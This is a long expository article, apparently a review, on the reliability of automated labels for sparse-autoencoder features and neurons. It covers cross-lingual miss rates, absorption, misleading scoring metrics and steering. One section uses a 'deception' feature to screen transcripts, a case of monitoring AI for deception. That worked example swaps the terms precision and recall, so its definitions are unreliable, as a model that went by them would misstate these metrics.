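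Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Smaller dictionaries of seven different designs showed the same decline with size. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one fires instead. For example, a mathematics feature might not fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature does, but "mathematics" would still look like an excellent label for the general feature.

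### The same sentence in Serbian

A label such as "diseases and conditions" doesn't mention a language, so a reader would expect the feature to fire on diseases in any language the model knows. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this expectation with Gemma 3 27B and labels from Neuronpedia. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and a program can convert one to the other without changing a word.

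Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences and found features that fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. A language model then discarded features whose labels were about spelling, grammar or a particular language. This left pairs of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$, and the miss rate for a version $c$ of the sentences is the share of pairs in which the feature doesn't fire on that version:

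$$\text{miss rate}(c) = \frac{\text{pairs } (i, s) \text{ where feature } i \text{ is silent on version } c \text{ of } s}{\text{all pairs } (i, s)}$$

If every sentence contained the concept in the feature's label, label precision would be one minus the miss rate. With labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the miss rates were:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
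|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average rate for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1%, about four times the rate for reworded English. The difference is much smaller at layer 16. In one example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. The pattern was similar with labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and in tests on two smaller Gemma models.

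The fourfold difference probably overstates the effect of language. Karne chose features that fired on the English and Russian versions, which favored those languages, and calls the gap an upper bound. The test also checks only the last token of each sentence, and a translation may end on a different word. Neither problem affects the comparison between the Serbian scripts, where Cyrillic still had 1.35 times as many misses as Latin at layer 53. Karne suggests this is because the model was trained on less Cyrillic Serbian, which is plausible but untested.

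A more serious problem is that some of the sentences don't fit the labels. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences, although 92% of the labels at least partly fit their features' top-activating examples. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, even though it fired on the English version. It's hard to call this a silent case, since the sentence has little to do with emergency preparedness. The miss rates therefore overstate how often labels fail on precision, but they are also evidence of off-label firing, which lowers recall. The hand check covered only misses, so it can't supply a corrected precision figure.

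### Using labels to find a detector

People also start with a concept, search for a feature with a matching label, and use that feature to detect the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with Neuronpedia labels in *AxBench*, using 500 labels for each of four dictionaries for Gemma 2 models.

For each label, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained the concept, and the Gemma models supplied ordinary texts for comparison. The test also included harder comparison texts that used a related word in an unrelated sense. For a label about river banks, one might mention a bank that lends money.

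The team reported AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC combines false positives and false negatives into one number, so readers can't calculate a label's precision or recall from it.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
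| A language model asked whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| The best feature in the dictionary, chosen using example texts | 0.917 |
| A classifier that counts words | 0.914 |
| The feature with that label | 0.695 |

The labelled feature did better than chance but far worse than a word counter. The gap between its score of 0.695 and the 0.917 reached by other features is more informative, because both scores come from the same dictionaries. The dictionaries usually contained a feature that performed well, but the label was on a different one.

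Part of that gap may come from how the team made the texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote most of those without it, so a detector trained on examples could partly learn to tell the two models' writing apart. Wu and colleagues say their word counter benefits from statistical quirks in generated text, and the search for the best feature could have benefited too, but the labelled feature had no such advantage. They still attribute the labelled feature's poor results at least partly to labels that focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

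*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) found the same ranking on ten of these concepts. An AI agent wrote 25 contrasting sentences for each concept and used them to calculate a direction in the model's activations. This direction detected the concept better than the feature whose label defined the concept. Writing 25 sentences takes little more work than searching a catalogue of labels.

Among SAE features, better detection did not bring better control over the model's output. On a steering test with a maximum score of 2, Wu and colleagues found that prompting the model averaged 0.894 and steering with the difference between average activations averaged 0.239. The features chosen using example texts were much better detectors than the labelled features, but they averaged 0.157 on steering, against 0.165 for the labelled ones. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers the explanation that most features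 are good either at detecting a concept in the input or at producing it in the output, but few are good at both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering scores. A label written from the passages on which a feature fires is therefore a poor guide to what the feature will do when amplified.

### When each error matters

Suppose an investigator has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain deception, and a feature labelled "deception". Suppose also that the label has the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 that Huang and colleagues found for neuron labels. The precision means that the feature fires on 64 of the deceptive transcripts. The recall means that these are half of all the transcripts it fires on, so it also fires on 64 honest ones.

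When the feature fires on a transcript, the investigator needs to know the label's recall, which is the share of flagged transcripts that contain deception. Recall is 0.50, so the transcript has only an even chance of containing deception. Higher label precision would mean that the feature caught more of the deceptive transcripts, but with the same recall, half of the transcripts it flagged would still be honest.

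Label precision matters more when the feature does not fire. It does not fire on 9,872 transcripts, 36 of which contain deception. Any one of the 9,872 is very likely to be honest, but mostly because deception is rare in the full set. An investigator who concluded that the whole group was free of deception would miss more than a third of all the deceptive transcripts. Karne's results suggest that the feature would miss even more if the transcripts were in Cyrillic Serbian, although its label would still be "deception".

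## What a feature does that its label does not say

Precision and recall measure how often a label is wrong, but not what the unit was doing in those cases. The invented feature, which fires on corrected numbers, got the label "medication dosages" from a corpus that included hospital records. On a corpus of railway announcements, its top-activating examples would all be corrected departure times, and an explainer would probably label the feature "train times". Both labels would look convincing beside their own examples, but neither mentions corrections.

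### Different text, different label

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google ran into this problem in 2021, two years before OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they studied an older language model that represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position as a neuron and the number there as its activation. People interpreted each neuron by reading the ten sentences that activated it most and looking for a pattern.

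Neuron 221 had a very clear pattern in a corpus of Quora questions, where the sentences that activated it most strongly were about what particular songs mean. In a corpus of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date and were about a proposed football stadium, the Battle of Britain and a record contract. In a corpus of novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had seen only one of these corpora would have had good reason to trust their label, but it would not have fit the other two.

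To find out how common this was, the team collected sets of ten sentences from four corpora (the fourth was another sample of Wikipedia). Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron, some were the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of the 768 numbers), and the rest were random sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not how the team had chosen the sentences.

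| Ten sentences chosen by | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest score on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The most worrying result is that people found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as they did for neurons, even though there is no particular reason for an arbitrary mixture of 768 numbers to stand for a concept. A clear pattern among top-activating examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern. The patterns also did not carry over between corpora, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

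Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each corpus covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from the 768 numbers BERT gives it, so the sentences at the far end of any direction differ from one corpus to the next. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end are often close neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Third, the annotators saw patterns that weren't there. One of the six found 0.56 patterns per direction, and another found 1.6.

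In each of the four corpora, between 23% and 30% of pairings of a neuron with a common word showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairings showed a steady trend in all four corpora. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends found in one corpus did not hold in all of them.

These were neurons in a small model, and the corpora were much narrower than the web-scale mixtures that researchers now use for labelling. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from two such mixtures score about equally well, so the illusion is probably less severe for SAE features labelled on broad text. But people often use the labels to interpret features on quite different text, such as an AI agent's working notes or a long exchange with a chatbot, which may be at least as different from the labelling corpus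 as a novel is from Quora.

### Concepts merged into one feature

Researchers built SAEs to separate mixed concepts, but training doesn't reward them for separating concepts completely. Suppose that, out of 100 medical passages, 60 mention both doctors and hospitals, 20 mention only doctors and 20 mention only hospitals. A tiny SAE has two features and can use only one per passage. If it has a doctor feature and a hospital feature, it misses a concept in each of the 60 passages that mention both. If it has a doctor feature and a feature for doctors and hospitals together, it makes errors only in the 20 passages that mention only hospitals. The merged feature therefore does better in training, although it is harder to interpret.

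In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) generalize this argument. They compare how many features a dictionary uses per input, how accurately it rebuilds the activations, and how far its features mix concepts. If the best dictionary for a given number of active features is a mixed one, any unmixed dictionary that is at least as accurate has to use more features per input. The number of extra features depends on how often concepts occur together in the training text, and it can be zero. The proof of that result assumes that concepts are directions at right angles to each other and that every feature is a plain sum of them. Mencattini and colleagues describe these assumptions as simplifications, not claims about real activations.

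A feature that merges two concepts, such as doctors and hospitals, would be hard to spot from its label. Because the concepts are related, the examples would look consistent, and an explainer might label them "medical care". That label would fit nearly everything the feature fires on, but a reader still wouldn't know which of the two concepts was present in a given case.

Zhang and Wang tested whether the problem is worse among the features that contribute most. They define the dominance of feature $i$ on an input $x$ as its share of the total activation:

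$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation, so if only two features are active, at 4 and 1.5, their dominance is 73% and 27%. Zhang and Wang averaged each feature's dominance over many inputs and used the averages to sort each dictionary's features into quarters. They then gave a judge model a feature's label and three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to order the passages by activation. Guessing would get the order right one time in six.

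The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the more than 600 dictionaries. It was about 5 or 6 points in two designs that cap the number of active features, and it was not significant in two others, Gated and JumpReLU. The JumpReLU result matters because Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, uses that design. But Zhang and Wang suspect that their training settings hid the effect, since JumpReLU showed the largest gap on artificial data. A further test that included public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B also extended the finding to larger models.

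Dominant features also did worse in 210 dictionaries trained on artificial data with known concepts, where Zhang and Wang could check directly whether a feature fired within a single concept. The judge model therefore doesn't seem to be causing the gap. The labels of dominant features are only slightly less reliable than average, but these features can take up a lot of a transcript. The ten features that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median dictionary, and over 30% in some.

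### General features with gaps

A mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because a separate algebra feature activates there. The sparsity term in SAE training explains this pattern, called absorption, because it penalizes each feature by its activation multiplied by the length of its direction.

Suppose a passage of algebra contains two directions, one for mathematics in general and one for algebra in particular, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The dictionary can represent the passage with both features active at 1. Or the algebra feature's direction can become the sum of the two, which has a length of $\sqrt{2}$, and the mathematics feature can stay silent. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalties differ:

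$$\underbrace{\lambda\,(1 \times 1 + 1 \times 1)}_{\text{both features fire}} = 2\lambda \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\lambda\,(1 \times \sqrt{2})}_{\text{only algebra fires}} \approx 1.41\lambda$$

Absorption makes the penalty on activation 29% smaller without reducing accuracy. In designs that limit the number of active features instead of penalizing activation, it leaves room for another feature to be active.

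Both labels are then misleading. The "mathematics" feature doesn't activate on some mathematical text, and its top-activating examples can't show this. The "algebra" label fits the text that activates the other feature, but that feature now also carries the general mathematics direction. A researcher who turned it off to remove algebra would also remove some of the model's representation of mathematics. A reader who saw no activity from the "mathematics" feature could easily conclude that the model wasn't representing mathematics.

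Zhang and Wang describe a related problem that they call sharding, in which several features write almost the same direction but fire in different contexts. A dictionary might have one feature for colour in descriptions of clothes and another for colour at the start of a sentence, but none for colour in general. They found a real example in a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small open model. One feature fired near "the" and the other near possessives such as "whose". In the test text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

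An explainer would presumably label one feature "definite articles" and the other "possessives". But when Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations in places where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the same output token, "aim", by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. The directions had this effect in 15 and 16 of the 18 usable prompts. Labels that describe the contexts that distinguish the features would omit this shared effect.

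In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicate directions as the average active feature. It's less clear how often near-duplicates involve sharding or absorption, and the following figures don't count confirmed cases. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, as sharding requires. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the other also did, which Zhang and Wang consider compatible with absorption.

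### Abstract labels over shallow triggers

A label can name an idea when the feature responds to a word, or even a few letters. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found several examples while trying to reproduce Anthropic's results from *Scaling Monosemanticity* in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public dictionaries with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

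| Label | What the feature did |
|---|---|
| references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Fired on "exposure" in a sentence about photography |
| references to coffee | Fired on "coffin" |
| the word "Morocco" and its variations or related concepts | Fired on "morsel" and "morals" |
| references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself |
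| references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts | Fired on 96.67% of all tokens |

The tokens a feature responds to explain some of the effects its label leaves out. The "references to coffee" feature appears to respond to the token "coff", and its effect on the output fits that reading. Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence in which five people at a funeral lower something. The model normally went on to write about a coffin, but when they turned the feature far down, it avoided that word and expressed the same idea with others, such as "casket".

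The "exposure" label could have arisen just as simply. If most of the passages given to the explainer were about radiation, noise or childhood experiences, the word "exposure" and the idea of exposure would have fitted them equally well, and nothing in them would have favored the word over the idea. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the label is wrong or the feature combines several ideas connected with exposure. In either case, the photograph would surprise a reader.

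The drinks feature's label is wrong in a different way. The feature depends on the words before the drink, and fires mainly after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", but the label names what usually comes next. The label is therefore wrong when something else follows one of these phrases, and when coffee appears without one.

The label about climate change is much less accurate. If one token in a thousand came from a discussion of climate change, a feature that fired on nearly every token would give this label a recall of about 0.1%. Ronge and colleagues found a group of features that fire on more than 90% of tokens, whose labels include "numerical data and associated statistics related to various topics" and "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings". They also found features that activate most strongly on the marker that opens every text. A feature labelled "monetary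 values and financial information" reached its maximum activation, 156, only on that marker.

These examples don't show how often labels are wrong, because Ronge and colleagues selected them. They argue that even a few easily found faults should worry anyone who wants to use the method for safety. They also found abstract labels that matched what the features did. A feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" fired strongly on "grief" and "sorrow" and more weakly on "aching", and the model's writing became sadder when they turned the feature up.

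The same doubt applies to the feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that fired on "dishonest" in the Claude Mythos Preview transcript. One test would be to use "dishonest" where nobody is guilty of anything, such as in a crossword clue, and then to describe a guilty person without moral vocabulary. If the feature fired only on the crossword clue, the label would name an idea the feature doesn't track.

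### What the feature does to the output

A feature's effect on the model can be quite different from what makes the feature fire. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, and raises the scores of words to do with war. A reader who knew only one of these facts would call it a business feature or a war feature, depending on which fact they knew. A reader who knew both could see it as a feature that helps the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

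Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of writing labels from the output side. One takes the feature's direction and calculates which output tokens it promotes and suppresses, much as a Neuronpedia dashboard does. The other turns the feature up on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases a language model then describes the tokens. They tested these labels and ordinary ones in two ways:

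- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five that didn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the fitting sentences.
- For the output test, the team turned up the feature, and then two other features chosen at random, while the model wrote text. The label passed if a judge model could use it to pick out the text that the right feature had produced. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

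Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test, and labels written from the output side usually did better on the output test. The gaps varied widely, and the largest were 15 to 30 points. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence tended to do best overall. The output test was hard for every method. Scores reached about 66% for features from the main stream of activations between layers, but only 45% to 50% for features from the MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that contain the neurons. The team calls this test fairly noisy.

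They then compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features in Gemma 2 2B, using only labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the labels | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both concern dramatic or suspenseful stories |
| Each describes a different part of one behaviour | 23% | Fires on political events; promotes days, weeks and months |
| The output label is more general | 23% | Promotes words about birdwatching as a whole |
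| No clear relation | 13% | Fires on notable places and organisations; promotes words about identity and purpose |

For 59 of the 100 features, the label accurately described what triggers the feature but left out something about what the feature does. A reader can recover part of this from a dashboard's list of promoted tokens, but not from the labels alone.

A feature's effect on the model's output can also be used to label features that have no label. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 dictionaries count as dead because they never fired on the labelling corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed new inputs for 1,850 of these features from the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. The inputs activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from MLP blocks. Most of the successful inputs consisted of the beginning-of-sequence marker and a single token, so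 the result shows that the features can fire, but not that they do so in ordinary use.

Many features have no simple effect on the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features that promote a coherent set of tokens. A feature qualified if its top ten tokens were spelled alike and had similar internal representations, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. The "panel" feature from the Neuronpedia example looks like a good candidate, but only about a quarter of features across the layers of Gemma 2 qualified.

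That fraction depends heavily on Liu and Deng's thresholds, which they based on the median feature in one layer. The spelling rule would also exclude a feature that promoted "doctor", "nurse" and "clinic". But in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, turning off a feature that did qualify changed the score of its top token more than turning off a comparable feature did. Features that didn't qualify may still affect the model in ways that a list of tokens can't capture. For example, a feature can change which earlier words the next layer attends to, and a label such as "legal terms" wouldn't describe that role.

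### Choosing a feature to steer with

People who want to change a model's behaviour often search for a feature with a suitable label and turn it up or down. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of steering works better in SAEs whose features are easier to label, using 90 SAEs for three models. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how often a judge model, given a feature's label, correctly predicts whether the feature fires. They scored steering by having a judge model rate whether the steered text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

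They then took every pair of dictionaries and checked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Kendall's tau summarises the results:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Between the dictionaries' rankings for interpretability and steering, it was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable dictionary was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The link was stronger in the sparsest dictionaries, with a tau of 0.54 when about 50 features were active per token, and indistinguishable from zero when 500 or more were active.

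Even this weak link disappeared, with tau at about zero, when Wang and colleagues looked only at features that steer well. They selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. The comparison is between whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the better-labelled of two features in the same dictionary steers better. It does fit Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that swapping the value of a single labelled neuron never changed GPT-2 XL's answer as predicted.

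Steering can also give different results at different strengths. Ronge and colleagues asked Llama to complete "My favorite sport is", which it normally completed with "baseball". They then turned up the layer's only tennis feature. At a strength of 1, the model switched to soccer and went on to mention basketball, but not tennis. At a strength of 2, it wrote about tennis. Other features needed quite different settings. A strength of 2 was enough to make the model name coffee as its favourite drink, while the sadness feature took 10 and a feature for hypothetical phrases took 15. Features in the middle layers generally worked best. Those in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and those in late layers often did very little. Labels don't specify which strength to try, so someone who tested the tennis feature only at 1 might wrongly conclude that its label was false.

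Similar labels make the choice harder still. Layer 18 alone has five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee, and measured how strongly all five features fired on each list. If the labels marked real differences, each feature should have been the most active on its own list. The scores below are sums of rescaled activations, so they are comparable only within a row:

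| List written for the label | Score of the feature with that label | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38, from "coffee and coffee-related experiences" |
| mentions of coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02, from the same feature |
| coffee and coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81, from "cafés and coffee culture" |
| cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18, from the same feature |
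| coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16, from "mentions of coffee and related terms" |

Two of the five features ranked first on their own lists, when one would be expected by chance. With only ten items per list, the test is too small to show that the labels carry no information about how the features differ. But the feature for wine and coffee and the feature for coffee's cultural significance were each the second weakest of the five on the list chosen for them. Ronge and colleagues conclude that trying steering with each feature is more useful than choosing between them by label.

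## Why a high label score is weak evidence

Some labels on Neuronpedia carry a score out of 100, and papers on labelling methods report average scores as evidence that their labels are good. To calculate a score, researchers give a judge model the label and some passages, ask it to predict where the unit fires, and compare its predictions with the real activations. The score depends heavily on which passages they choose, and the usual choice makes it easy for a bad label to score well.

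### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring along with its labels for GPT-2 XL. The judge model reads the label and predicts an activation for every token in a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $p_t$ and the real ones $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(p_t - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}}$$

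Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the averages of the real and predicted activations. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Suppose the invented feature's activations on "dispense", "50", "mg" and "once" are 0, 8.6, 0 and 0, and a judge given the label "medication dosages" predicts 0, 9, 3 and 0. The score is 0.94, even though the label leaves out the reason the feature fired.

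Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to be a capable model and predict a value for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that need less compute and use yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge gets the label and a mixture of passages, and predicts which passages make the unit fire. In fuzzing, it gets the label and a passage with some tokens marked, and predicts whether those tokens make the unit fire. With the label "medication dosages", it should accept a mark on "50" in "dispense 50 mg once a day" and reject a mark on "day".

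The invented feature shows how detection can go wrong. Suppose its corpus has 10 million tokens, cut into 312,500 passages of 32 tokens. The counts are the same as before: 50,000 numbers, 2,000 of them dosages, and 1,000 firings, 100 of them on dosages. Each number is in a different passage. The test uses 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 random passages on which it doesn't. If the judge applies each label perfectly to the text it can see, the results are:

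| Label | F1 | Detection accuracy, strongest firings only | Detection accuracy, firings of all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| medication dosages | 0.07 | about 100% | 55% |
| numbers and quantities | 0.04 | 92% | 92% |
| numbers that contradict an earlier number | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The right-hand column ranks the labels in exactly the reverse order of their F1. The correct label does no better than guessing, because the earlier number is outside the 32-token passage and the judge never sees a contradiction. The label "numbers and quantities" does well because the test has equal numbers of firing and silent passages, which makes its accuracy a simple average:

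$$\text{detection accuracy} = \frac{\text{label recall} + (1 - s)}{2}$$

The quantity $s$ is the share of silent passages that fit the label. For "numbers and quantities", label recall is 100% and $s$ is about 16%, which gives a score of 92% on the balanced test. In the corpus, the feature is silent on 49 of every 50 numbers, but the score does not reflect this.

Testing on firings of all strengths does expose "medication dosages" as too narrow. It does nothing to expose a label that is too broad.

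### A neuron that fires only on "2000"

Huang and colleagues showed with a short calculation that simulation scores have the same weakness. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001", half the label is wrong, and a test that used the two years equally often would find a precision of 0.5.

OpenAI scored each label on ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", and the label predicts them correctly. Only a passage containing "2001" can reveal the mistake, so everything depends on whether one turns up among the five random passages. If a fraction $p$ of the passages in the corpus contain "2001", the probability of this is:

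$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 99.5% chance that the test includes no such passage and the label gets a perfect score. The test would need almost 700 random passages to have an even chance of including one. A detection test with 50 random passages would include one about 5% of the time, and the resulting mistake would usually lower the accuracy from 100% to 99%.

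Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by writing test sentences from the label itself, so about half of the sentences for this neuron would contain "2001". Among the 300 high-scoring GPT-2 XL labels they tested this way, the correlation between a label's simulation score and its F1 was −0.1. A label with a score of 0.95 was no more likely to be accurate than one with 0.82.

Simulation scores may still be useful across a wider range. All 300 labels scored at least 0.8, and a correlation within such a narrow range can be near zero even if low-scoring labels are much worse. OpenAI also described a score above 0.8 only as a sign that the label accounts for most of a neuron's behaviour at its highest activations. But people who filter labels by score usually choose among the high-scoring ones, and in that range the score did not predict F1.

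### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether 18 measures of label quality can recognise a label that is too narrow or too broad. They started with the list of inputs that fit a correct label, and damaged it in two ways:

- The missing-labels test removes half of the inputs from the list at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad.

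A sensible measure should give the damaged list a lower score. The team counted the share of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passed if this share was above 90% in both tests, for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. These are some of the results for the real neurons:

| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Overall result |
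|---|---|---|---|
| Label recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Label precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Correlation, random inputs only | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |

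Only five of the 18 measures passed, and all five are in this table. Cosine similarity treats the list of activations and the list of fitting inputs as two vectors and compares their directions. AUPRC combines precision and recall over every possible threshold.

The measures behind the common scores are among those that fail. Detection scoring with equal numbers of firing and silent passages estimates balanced accuracy, though some papers report AUROC instead. OpenAI's simulation score is a correlation over top-activating and random passages. Correlation passes both tests when all the inputs are random, so it fails because top-activating inputs are added.

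Scoring measures fail mostly on rare concepts. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in a thousand and its label fits exactly those passages. If the label also fitted an equal number of random passages, its F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67, but its balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995. In the team's simulations, every measure except label recall could detect overly broad labels when the concept appeared in more than 10% of inputs. SAE training makes features fire rarely, so they fall in the range where the failing measures work worst.

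The choice of inputs also mattered when Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They tested how consistently each measure scored correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation got 0.88 with random inputs and 0.66 with a mixture of top and random inputs.

Top-activating passages are still useful in the test because a rare feature would usually not fire in a few dozen random passages, leaving nothing to correlate. A purely random test of such a feature has to be very large, and the judge model has to read all of it.

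### Good scores from random networks

Even an accurate label doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random numbers in place of the learned weights. These randomized models can't do anything useful with language. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write and judge labels for 100 features from each SAE.

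In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The scores differed more in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found a clear difference in label scores between trained and random one-layer transformers.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the trained model a fresh set of random numbers for every occurrence of a word. Scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the main result arises because even a random network represents the word "stop" in much the same way each time it appears, and an SAE can turn that regularity into a feature. The label "the word 'stop'" would be accurate and would correctly receive a high score. Consistent with this, features from the random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while features from the trained models became less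 tied to particular tokens in later layers.

A dictionary can therefore get a high average score even if it is full of features for single words. Heap and colleagues argue that we can't tell from these averages whether SAEs find anything more in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more.

Labels can also score well when the SAE itself is partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran most of the tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on Gemma 2 2B with its normal weights. In one version of the SAE, they kept each feature's decoder direction close to a random starting direction throughout training. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features and then took a detection test on each, with 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 random passages where it didn't. Average accuracy was 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

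The restricted SAE was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to be learned. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, could train without any such limit. Detection scores depend only on when a feature fires, so it is not very surprising that they barely changed. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

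Together, these results suggest that detection scores depend on whether a feature fires in a regular pattern and hardly at all on what the feature adds to the model's activations. The label scores come from a single training run, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is weak evidence either way.

### Scores that change with the sample

Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, scored about 250 features each from Pythia-160M and a larger open model, Apertus-8B, then rescored them, changing one thing at a time: the random draw of example passages, the corpus, the explainer model, or the wording of the label.

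They measured how far each feature kept its own score with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

An ICC of 1 means a feature gets the same score every time. The team treats an ICC below 0.5 as poor. Each cell below shows the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
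|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
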